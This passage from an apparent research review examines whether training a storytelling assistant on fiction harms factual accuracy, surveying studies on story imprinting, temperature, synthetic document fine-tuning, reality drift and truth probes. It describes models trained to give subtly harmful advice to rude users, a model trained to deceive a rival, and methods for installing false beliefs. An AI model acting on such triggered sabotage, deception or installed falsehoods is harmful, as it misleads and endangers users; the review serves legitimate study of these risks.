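Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on documents about the constitution recalled it better and hallucinated less about it than models trained on the same information rewritten as chats. In each chat, a user asked a question and the assistant replied with the information. The researchers think that a model learns facts most easily from documents, and learns from chats how the assistant behaves. When the assistant in a training chat states something the model has never come across, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up.

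PIP's training data consist entirely of such exchanges, and the assistant makes things up in every reply. If the explanation is correct, training on these exchanges is riskier than training on stories as plain documents. Experiments by Vetter and colleagues also suggest this, since chats based on harmful content did more damage than human-written documents.

### From requested stories to ordinary chat

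*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments whose training data most resemble a storytelling assistant's. In each example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one, usually 500 to 1,000 words about one person helping another. The researchers then tested the assistant in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these stories. In some, the person seeking help insults the helper, who then starts to give subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. When just 100 of the stories had this plot, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user was polite. In one example, it told a rude user to bypass a circuit breaker.

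Stories without sabotage had almost no such effect. After training on them, the assistant gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent before, and never to polite ones. What the assistant's characters did affected its advice far more than writing fiction on request did.

The assistant also picked up attitudes that no character in the stories put into words. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on stories about a helper who always gives good advice but whose body language suggests that they like or dislike spreadsheets. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting someone, the model chose the spreadsheet task 36 per cent of the time before training. This rose to 66 per cent after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets and fell to 16 per cent after stories about helpers who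 disliked them.

Neutral versions of the stories moved the figure to 43 per cent, so even fiction with no intended message changed the model's choices a little. The change was much larger in another experiment, which trained GPT-4.1 on stories where some characters argued for helping people alive today and others for protecting future generations. When the model had to choose between two charities, it picked the one for future generations 69.2 per cent of the time, up from 16.3 per cent before training. Its answers to open questions on the same subject hardly changed.

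The assistant copied some characters more than others. In one set of stories, polite and helpful characters talked about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. The researchers swapped the bees and crows in half the runs, so the choice of animal cannot explain the gap.

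If made-up claims spread in the same way, a storytelling model's factual answers may depend on which characters make things up. A wise adviser who answers every question with a riddle could harm those answers more than a drunken sailor who tells the same riddles, because the adviser resembles an assistant. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments did not count factual errors. The stories were also artificial and had little plot. In a base model, the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary text.

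In rare cases in the same experiments, a trained model replied to a user with descriptive prose like that in its training stories instead of a normal chat message. The researchers were studying the characters' habits, so they excluded those replies from their results. In a test of factual spillover, any such reply to a factual question would count as a failure.

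## Do imagination and factual error rise and fall together?

Some researchers regard invention and hallucination as a single ability. If they are right, training a model to be more imaginative will also make it produce more factual errors, whatever training data the developer chooses.

### The case for a single ability

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) gathered the early arguments for this view in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*. They point to Copernicus's claim that the Earth circles the Sun, which people at the time considered plainly wrong, and to Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. They also cite brain research suggesting that people create by recombining memories, and compare this to what a model does when it hallucinates. Finally, they cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has linked hallucination to AI's creative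 potential.

The historical examples are weak evidence that imagination and error rise together. Copernicus was right that the Earth orbits the Sun, and Fleming's accident became a discovery only because he investigated it. Jiang and colleagues divide creative work into a divergent phase, which produces many ideas, and a convergent phase, which sorts the valuable ones from the harmful ones. If the sorting works, the final answer need not contain more errors.

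Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, make a more technical argument. A model that wrote only what its training data directly supported would never produce anything new. To be original, it must sometimes choose continuations that the data make unlikely. In a story, readers may admire the result, but in an answer to a factual question it will often be false. They express the trade-off as

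accuracy + α × creativity = κ

Here α is the weight given to creativity, and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any gain in creativity must lower accuracy.

However, Mohsin and colleagues assume that the sum is constant and do not derive it, so the equation only restates their view. Training can also improve both quantities. HARPO made five Qwen models better at creative writing and, according to Yu and colleagues' own detector, less prone to hallucination. Text can be both new and true, as when a model correctly multiplies two numbers it has never seen together.

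Mohsin and colleagues accept that unlikely choices do not reduce accuracy when many continuations are valid, as in fiction. But they worry that a model has no explicit way to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, so a setting that suits a story will also make it more likely to guess about a rare fact.

In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, creative technology researcher Oliver Bown replied to Altman that people are creative without getting their facts wrong. A doctor can invent a bedtime story and prescribe the right dose the next morning. Bown describes creativity as a search that involves both generating and evaluating ideas. The search is "blind" because nobody knows the solution in advance, but it isn't random. A radar beam is blind in the same sense, yet it sweeps the sky systematically.

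One of Bown's examples is a supermarket app that suggested original recipes, including one for a drink that would have released chlorine gas. The app could generate recipes but failed to evaluate them, and making its recipes less original would not have fixed that.

Bown's objection shows that creativity doesn't require factual error, but not that language models separate the two as well as people do. Bown thought GPT-4-generation models were much better at generating ideas than at judging them against a user's goals.

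### What temperature does

Much of the evidence for a trade-off comes from changing a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a score, s. The software divides every score by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities:

probability of a fragment = e^(s/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(s/T) over all fragments)

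Suppose a user asks for a planet with rings, and the model can give only four answers. It assigns scores of 4 to Saturn, 2 to Uranus and 1 to Jupiter, which all have rings, and 0 to Venus, which has none. The last column of the table shows how many different correct answers we should expect if the user asks 50 times.

| Setting | Saturn | Uranus | Jupiter | Venus (wrong) | Different correct answers in 50 attempts |
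|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.6 | 95.8% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.1 |
| T = 1.0 | 83.1% | 11.2% | 4.1% | 1.5% | 2.9 |
| T = 1.0, with Uranus and Jupiter also scoring 4 | 33.1% | 33.1% | 33.1% | 0.6% | 3.0 |

Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increases both variety and error, even though the scores and the model's knowledge stay the same. Training could instead raise the scores of the neglected correct answers, as in the last row. The model would then give more varied answers and fewer wrong ones at the same temperature.

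Temperature also never changes the order of the scores. If Venus had the highest score, lowering the temperature would make the model give the wrong answer more often. This helps explain why the lowest temperature isn't always the most accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and a temperature of zero gave the best accuracy in only 60 per cent of them. With the shorter documents, accuracy typically differed by about 2 points between the best and worst temperatures, and by more than 70 between the best and worst models.

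Other tests also found that temperature had small or uneven effects. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) cites an experiment in which temperatures from 0 to 1.6 made no significant difference to accuracy in problem-solving. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 slightly reduced both "defective" hallucinations and the "intelligent" ones that the benchmark treats as creative. The largest fall in defective hallucinations was from 5.0 to 4.5 per cent. On a test of common sense in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025), temperatures above 0.5 lowered accuracy considerably while adding almost no variety. Higher temperatures can therefore cause more errors without a proportional increase in creativity.

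### Creativity and hallucination, layer by layer

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, tried to measure the trade-off inside a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally answers from the last one, but the team also extracted answers from earlier layers. They chose quiz questions and Google searches with at least three accepted answers, and collected 50 responses to each question from each layer.

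In the study, the hallucination score was the share of responses that were wrong, and the creativity score was the number of different correct answers, counted after software grouped answers with similar meanings. If 10 of 50 responses to the question about ringed planets were wrong, and the other 40 were split among Saturn, Uranus and Jupiter, the hallucination score would be 0.2 and the creativity score 3.

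When the team raised the temperature of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.6 to 1.0, its creativity and hallucination scores both rose. Among four Llama models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, the larger ones also tended to be more creative and to hallucinate more. The team concluded that creativity comes with hallucination.

We would expect the temperature result from the table of planets. It can be explained without treating invention and error as one ability, since naming Uranus instead of Saturn takes no imagination. The team tested only two temperatures and used a definition of creativity that they acknowledge is narrow. The comparison of models is also hard to interpret because the four came from different generations of Llama and so differed in more than size.

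Another of the team's results counts against a fixed trade-off. To find the best layer, He and colleagues added each layer's accuracy to its creativity score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and gave the two equal weight. This is the sum in Mohsin and colleagues' equation with α set to 1. If that sum were constant, every layer would score the same, but a seven-billion-parameter Llama model scored highest at layer 8 of 32 on both sets of questions. The equation might still hold with another value of α, but its supporters would need to specify and justify that value.

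### Does reducing hallucination reduce creativity?

If hallucination and creativity were the same ability, methods that suppress one should suppress the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected this when they applied three such methods to models with between 1 and 70 billion weights:

- Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
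- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the scores from a late layer with those from an earlier one, and favours words whose scores have risen between the two.
- Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

The team measured creativity on two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, with more and more of the usual techniques banned. In CS4, models must write stories that meet up to 39 requirements. On each benchmark, the team measured divergent creativity (variety and novelty) separately from convergent creativity (whether the result does what the task requires).

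For programs, the divergent score was the share of techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem, and the convergent score was the share of programs that worked and obeyed the bans. For stories, the divergent score was the variety of word sequences, and the convergent score combined coherence with the share of requirements met.

| Method | Change in divergent creativity, programs | Change in divergent creativity, stories |
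|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Mostly higher, by up to 12.5% | About 2 to 8% higher |
| DoLa | Mostly lower, by up to 2.5% | About 2 to 8% lower |
| RAG | Between 5% lower and 3% higher | Not tested |

The percentages are relative to each model's score without the method. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any of the methods. The temperature was 1.0 throughout, so it can't explain the differences.

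CoVe and DoLa both aim to reduce hallucination, but CoVe increased variety while DoLa decreased it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead a model to consider alternatives it would otherwise miss. They also found that activity in early layers was the best predictor of novel programs, which might explain DoLa's effect, since DoLa lowers a word's score when the early layers predict it. When they strengthened the layers most associated with creativity and weakened those least associated with it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

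The team reported only creativity scores, which leaves an important gap. They relied on earlier research for the claim that each method reduces hallucination, and did not test this in their own models and tasks. They acknowledge that RAG may have had little effect because it retrieved unhelpful documents. The divergent score for programs also counts unusual techniques whether or not the program works, so part of CoVe's gain could have come from unusual programs that failed.

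### Scoring both in the same answer

In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models and scored each answer for imagination and for hallucination.

Some prompts asked for a story that stayed within a list of facts. One list included a character, Priya, who can tell left from right by touch, and a marble floor with raised cracks. A model had Priya feel her way out by using the cracks as a map, which scored highly for imagination with no sign of unsupported detail. In another story, a model had a character recognise a spice stall's customer from the weight of some coins, which counted as hallucination because nothing in the facts made it possible.

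The team compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of the 189 correlations, 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. For example, models that wrote more imaginative stories tended to add fewer unsupported details (a correlation of −0.60 in the simplest version of the scores).

This is strong evidence against the idea that imaginative models must hallucinate more, but weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. Two of the three scoring versions gave less credit for imagination when an answer broke the rules or contained unsupported material, which made a negative correlation more likely. The overall correlation was −0.41 with the automatic scores but only −0.14 with human ratings. It also shrank to −0.09 when the team adjusted for the models' general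 ability. More capable models may simply be better at both inventing things and following the facts they are given.

In four Llama models, He and colleagues found the opposite relationship, with creativity and hallucination rising together. The two studies used different models, and one counted varied quiz answers while the other rewarded invention within set limits. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) used a third measure and found that success at meeting chemical requirements tended to fall as novelty and diversity rose. The correlation therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as creative.

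### Why these correlations say little about training on fiction

Temperature changes how software uses a model's scores to choose each word, whereas training changes the scores themselves. A developer can set a high temperature for a story and a low one for the next factual question, and the first setting doesn't carry over. The effects of training last, and experiments with temperature can't show whether training a model to favour fiction and metaphor will affect its factual answers.

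Two models usually differ in size, training data and assistant training, any of which could affect both imagination and accuracy. Even a perfect correlation between the two across 79 models would therefore not show what happens when a developer trains one of those models on fiction.

These studies also measured creativity and error on the same task, and often in the same answer. Factual spillover involves separate requests for fiction and for facts, and a model could invent freely in every story but still answer factual questions correctly.

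*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train three Qwen models on Codenames, a game in which players find associations between words. The models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights became better at reasoning but less creative, while the one with 8 billion became modestly more creative and slightly less precise. Within each model, the two abilities moved in opposite directions, as the trade-off view predicts. But the direction differed between models, so knowing that the training was creative would not have been enough to predict its effect on accuracy. The researchers tested reasoning, not recall of facts, and the game involved no fiction.

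Training on fiction could still have the same effect as raising the temperature. If it narrowed the gaps between the scores a model assigns to possible answers to factual questions, the model would pick wrong answers more often at a temperature of 1.0, even though the correct answer still had the highest score. Those extra errors would disappear at a temperature of zero. If training instead gave a wrong answer the highest score, lowering the temperature would make that error more frequent.

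## Does training on invented facts blur the line between real and made-up things?

Some researchers deliberately train a model to give a wrong answer the highest score. They do this to see how the model would behave if it held a particular false belief, for example that it was in ordinary use during a test. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that present an invented fact as true. SDF often works, but it can also make the model treat unrelated made-up things as real.

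A story or a metaphor usually comes with signs that the reader shouldn't take it literally. SDF documents are deliberately written without these signs, so in Searle's terms they are closer to lies than to fiction. Experiments with SDF therefore show how unmarked inventions can affect a model. Openly fictional stories may have a very different effect.

### How researchers install a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used SDF to install 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Their method has four steps:

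1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and suggest ideas for each kind.
3. Have a language model write the documents, then criticise and revise each one.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents, each marked with a tag, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and use LoRA to train the model to predict the text.

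The invented documents contain about 20 million words or word fragments, all supporting one claim. The model usually began to believe the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Clear, consistent support for the claim mattered much more than realism, and it made no difference whether the experts and institutions in the documents were famous or fictional. Varied documents led the model to apply the claim to related subjects more than paraphrases of one text did.

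*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes a newer version of the method, with a final editing step that removes hedging and any allusion to the true fact, so nothing in the text casts doubt on the false one.

### How deeply does the model believe it?

A model might repeat a false claim without using it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested whether the model applied the claim to other tasks, whether it kept to the claim under pressure, and whether its internal activity represented the claim as true.

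The researchers tested whether the model applied the claim about cakes by asking it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To put the model under pressure, they told it that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim in a four-turn conversation. They used truth probes for the internal test.

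After SDF, the model passed most of these tests unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. For instance, when trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used the law to solve physics problems but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. A model given a false claim only in its system prompt also used the claim in other tasks, but often gave it up when challenged.

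The ordinary truth probes classified most installed claims as true. The team then trained stricter probes to detect any consistent difference between installed falsehoods and true statements. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. One of the stricter probes relied partly on internal activity associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some installed claims a little like hypotheticals. The researchers warn that such differences need not mean disbelief. The documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could detect that difference.

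### When unrelated inventions start to seem real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that SDF can also make a model more likely to treat fictional or made-up things as real, even if they are unrelated to its documents and never mentioned in them. They call this reality drift.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on four sets of about 40,000 documents. Each set described an AI assistant with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animals or a habit of promoting itself. The assistant (PRISM-4) and its company (Nexus Research) were invented. In one document, the company's billing department answers Stanford University's complaint about a charge of $12,750.

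The team then tested the models on 146 other names. Fifty belonged to real people, places and things, such as Marie Curie and penicillin, and 49 came from well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts and HAL 9000. The team made up the other 47, including Orrenhaus Labs and Fostinel Serum, and searched the web to check that nothing matched them.

For each name, the researchers gave the model a prompt such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is" and measured the probability of each possible ending:

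belief = P("real") ÷ (P("real") + P("fictional"))

If "real" has a probability of 3 per cent and "fictional" has 1 per cent, the belief score is 75 per cent, even though the model would usually write something else. The researchers averaged the score over seven wordings and several system prompts, adjusting for endings of different lengths. They then calculated

separation = average belief in real things − average belief in made-up things

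reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

A separation of 100 means the model always distinguishes real things from made-up ones, and zero means it doesn't distinguish them at all. The table gives averages over the four sets of documents. The last column shows results for grafting, a variant of SDF that the team designed to reduce the drift.

| Model | Measure | Before training | After SDF | After grafting |
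|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Separation, real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Separation, real and known fiction | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Separation according to truth probes | 30.0 | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | General capability | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Separation, real and made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Separation, real and known fiction | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
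| Llama-3.3-70B | Separation according to truth probes | 28.6 | 11.1 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General capability | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Qwen's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. Its probability for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

General capability, an average of scores on science, knowledge, instruction-following and tool use, fell by about 6 points in both models, far less than the separation did. In a check on 125 of the names, Qwen's average belief in real things hardly changed after SDF, going from 91.3 to 91.5 per cent, while its belief in made-up things rose from 5.7 to 60.1 per cent. A factual test with questions only about real things could therefore miss most of the drift. The errors would appear when somebody asked about something that doesn't exist, perhaps because they had misremembered the name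 of a drug.

Sutradhar and Roger found a milder version of the same effect. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact, and tested them on a similar list of names. Average belief in made-up things rose from 0.8 to 34.3 per cent, but belief in known fiction rose only from 0.2 to 6.3 per cent. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic did not clearly change, so false beliefs can increase without an obvious loss of ability.

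### Does the model really believe in these things?

A model that gives "real" a high score in a forced choice won't necessarily say that the thing is real in conversation. For most wordings, the two endings together usually had a probability of less than 5 per cent in the original models. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models finish their answers freely and had another model judge whether each answer treated the thing as real. They left out answers that the judge could not classify.

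| Model after SDF | Known fiction, forced choice | Known fiction, free answers | Made-up things, forced choice | Made-up things, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.8% | 17.6% | 71.3% | 65.0% |

The drift for made-up things was nearly as large in free answers as in the forced choice, but the forced choice greatly exaggerated the model's belief in known fiction. The 55 per cent figure for Harry Potter comes from a forced choice, so it probably overstates how often the model would describe him as a real person.

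The model may also simply have come to favour the word "real". Belief in real things was already above 90 per cent and had little room to rise, so a general preference for "real" would mostly raise the score for made-up things. If training had multiplied the odds of "real" by 25 for every name, belief in made-up things would have risen from 5.7 to about 60 per cent, and belief in real things from 91.3 to 99.6 per cent. The separation would have fallen by 46 points, which is most of the 54-point fall in the 125-name check. But belief in real things stayed at about 91 per cent, so this preference can't explain the whole result.

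In the truth probes, by contrast, the gap between Qwen's average belief in real things and in made-up things narrowed mainly because its belief in real things fell, from 76 to 60 per cent. Its belief in made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 per cent.

Averages like these can move even if a model still ranks real things above unreal ones. Nutter and colleagues therefore also measured how often the probes scored a real thing higher than a fictional or made-up one (chance is 50 per cent). This fell from 84 to 65 per cent for Qwen but only from 84 to 82 per cent for Llama, although Llama's answers had drifted about as far. Llama seems to have kept much of the distinction internally while using it less in its answers.

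The damage also seems to affect the distinction between real and made-up things more than the distinction between true and false statements in general. After SDF, the same probes in the Qwen models ranked ordinary true statements above false ones 87 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt, down from 97 to 100 per cent before.

Some of the drift disappeared with more training. In a second stage, the team fine-tuned the models on an average of about 4,100 chats that taught them to deny having an unusual trait when questioned, while still showing it at other times. The share of free answers that treated made-up things as real then fell from 58.2 to 4.3 per cent for Qwen and from 65.0 to 22.0 per cent for Llama. The chats had nothing to do with Orrenhaus Labs, so the models probably still had the information needed to recognise made-up names. However, training them to deny one thing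 may also have made them more likely to deny others. On the forced choice, Qwen's belief in real things fell to 68.1 per cent.

### Why grafting reduces the drift

Nutter and colleagues suspected that SDF interferes with what a model learned in post-training. In grafting, they keep the two apart by training a base model on the invented documents, recording how its weights change, and adding that change to the post-trained model:

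grafted model = post-trained model + (base model after SDF − base model)

The two models have the same structure, so the developer can add the change to each weight in one to the matching weight in the other. The result approximates a model that learned the false fact before being trained as an assistant, without repeating the assistant training.

Grafting avoided 68 per cent of Qwen's drift on made-up things and 78 per cent of Llama's. The grafted models still accepted the invented company and assistant as real, with average belief scores of about 98 per cent, but they showed the trained traits less strongly. Llama scored 42.5 out of 100 for its unusual behaviour after grafting, compared with 74.6 after ordinary SDF. Some of the reduction in drift could therefore be because the training had a weaker effect overall.

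The team also trained Qwen on documents about five false claims, without any unusual trait. Ordinary SDF lowered the separation from 87.3 to 67.4, a much smaller fall than with the PRISM-4 documents. However, it lowered general capability more than those documents did, from 78.9 to 63.6. With grafting, the separation was 80.5 and general capability was 78.1. Grafting helped less in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, where it avoided 37 per cent of the drift in a single training run.

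A test with OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of its training, supports the team's explanation. When the researchers trained the SDF update on the version from just before post-training and added that update to the finished assistant, the separation fell only from 72.1 to 69.5. Updates trained on versions saved during or after post-training lowered it to between 41.8 and 48.7.

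They also used the slower procedure that grafting imitates. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model on the animal-welfare documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then gave it their own assistant training. The resulting model treated PRISM-4 as real, but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a control model trained on ordinary text alone. Documents full of inventions don't always cause serious drift. The stage at which a model learns them seems to matter. The ordinary text may also have helped, because the version that received SDF after assistant training was trained only on the invented documents.

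This is consistent with how assistants usually identify Hogwarts as fictional, even though the base models they are built from learn from enormous amounts of fiction. PIP's training came after assistant training, so grafting its update might reduce any drift, but it could also weaken the style. When Nutter and colleagues grafted an update trained on chats containing harmful advice, the model showed almost no emergent misalignment until they multiplied the update by about 2.5 to 3.

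### Can a label or an instruction to pretend prevent belief?

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model would come to believe a claim that the training text identified as false. In some runs, they put a notice at the top of each document stating that somebody had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. In others, they added a list of the false points. They even labelled the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

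In another version, the researchers trained the model on chats between a user and an assistant. In the system prompt, they set out the false account, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. They removed this prompt before testing the model. They also tried putting a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents.

| What the model saw in training | Effect on belief in the claim |
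|---|---|
| Documents labelled as false | Weaker only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge |
| Chats labelled as false | Weaker only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | None for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, and weaker on some tests for the others |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend | No belief in any of the claims |

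The labels didn't stop the model from learning the false claims, even though the original model could identify the labelled documents as false when asked. A model can evidently learn a falsehood that it is able to detect. Pretence protected the model better, but was fully effective only in chats.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend directs the training towards the model's ability to play roles and leaves its usual truthful character alone. This resembles Marks and colleagues' comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play. It also fits a result in *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a forum post about a model trained on documents saying that Qwen3 believed a claim even though it was false. The model acted as if it believed the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. A model can therefore learn that a belief belongs to a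 particular character.

A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that the system prompt in the chats contained the whole false account, so the model could produce the target answers by following the prompt, without learning anything new. However, the documents with an instruction to pretend also began with a summary of the false account, and the model still learned some of the claims from them. Both explanations may be partly right, since assistant training teaches a model to follow system prompts in chats but not introductions to documents.

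Slocum and colleagues tested the model only after removing the instruction to pretend, so their experiment also doesn't show how the model would behave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts could bring back behaviour that otherwise seemed to have gone. This situation might arise when a user starts a game of make-believe and then asks a sincere question in the same conversation.

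### Would openly fictional training have the same effect?

The experiment with chats is encouraging for a storytelling assistant, because a request for a story calls for invention, much like an instruction to pretend. But Slocum and colleagues' instruction specified exactly which claims were false, whereas the model has to work out from PIP-One's prompts that its answer need not be true.

The effect of training on novels is harder to judge. Human readers who see "a novel" on a cover know the story is made up, but a model trained on the text might treat those words like the labels that failed in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. Novels also describe invented people and places in consistent detail, as SDF documents do.

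PIP-One is unlikely to install any one false belief, because it contains far less text than SDF usually needs and makes no consistent claim about the world. Reality drift could still occur, since it affects things that the training text never mentions. PIP's small size may add to the risk. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, another forum post, describes SDF experiments in which unrelated beliefs shifted in a model with three billion weights but stayed largely stable in one with eight billion. A large model isn't necessarily safe, though, because Nutter and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion weights drifted badly.

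None of these experiments measured reality drift after training on openly fictional text. Slocum and colleagues' test of pretence measured belief only in the claims they had tried to install. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same invented company into news reports, novels and user-requested stories, training a separate copy of a model on each type of text, and comparing the separation scores. The test should also include practical questions about other made-up names, such as how much Fostinel Serum an adult can safely take. A model that recommends a dose has made a factual error, even if it identifies Fostinel Serum as fictional when asked directly.

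## Does a model that plays a role still represent what is true?

If a model recommends a dose of a drug that it can identify as fictional, it has the right information but doesn't use it. Training on fiction could cause many such errors. To detect them, researchers need evidence beyond the model's ordinary answers of what it represents as true, and they often use truth probes to get it.

### How a truth probe works

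When a language model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A truth probe is a formula that turns one of these lists into a score. Researchers run statements of known truth through the model, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany", and record the numbers at the end of each statement. They then fit the formula

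score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the model's numbers, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b so that true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The language model doesn't change. If the formula also separates true statements from false ones in data it was not fitted on, the model's activity must contain information that correlates with truth.

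A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting familiarity or plausibility rather than truth, because true statements also tend to be more familiar and more plausible. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task for itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the detected information when it answers.

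### When a probe detects the expected answer

In ordinary conversation, the true answer is usually also the one people expect from an assistant. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1, that it should tell to an ally but misreport to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters deceived the rival every time.

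Jayabahu fitted a probe for the secret number on conversations with allies, then tested it on conversations with rivals. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, scoring a secret 1 above a secret 0 only 0.6 per cent of the time. With allies, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either, and its failure with rivals doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation ranked the secret numbers correctly every time, so the truth was recoverable from the model's activity in both. However, this probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, and it may only have found a copy of the number in the prompt.

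Training on fiction could cause the same confusion. If a model has learned that a fable is the expected reply, a probe's scores might fall even though the model still represents the facts.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build a probe without this weakness. They told Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, that it was "opposite day" and it should give the opposite of every real answer. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the scores of an ordinary probe reversed too. They therefore fitted a new probe on questions asked both with and without this instruction, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both cases.

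They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which it appeared to praise the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. The new probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it ranked false answers about chakras above true ones. After the conversation, the model answered 95 per cent of general questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. Role-play can therefore change how a model represents the topic of the conversation without affecting unrelated facts, and a test limited to unrelated facts would miss the change.

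The change can be temporary. In another script, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Openly fictional stories had much less effect. The scores barely moved when the user had asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more in a story about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model under test. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that an instruction to pretend can prevent belief, but Lampinen and colleagues tested only two stories and did not train the model on either.

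### Training a model to be Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested the effect of training a model to play a role. They chose ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because all the statements are false, any difference in how a model treats the two sets is more likely to come from the role than from whether the statements are true.

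The team used three kinds of training:

- For ordinary fine-tuning, they used LoRA to train a separate copy of the model on 300 questions and in-character answers for each character.
- For character training, another model wrote answers that followed a short account of the character's voice and worldview. The model under test learned to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers, then trained on descriptions of itself written as the character.
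- For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They tested these models on 13 categories of statement, from denials of historical atrocities to simple geography.

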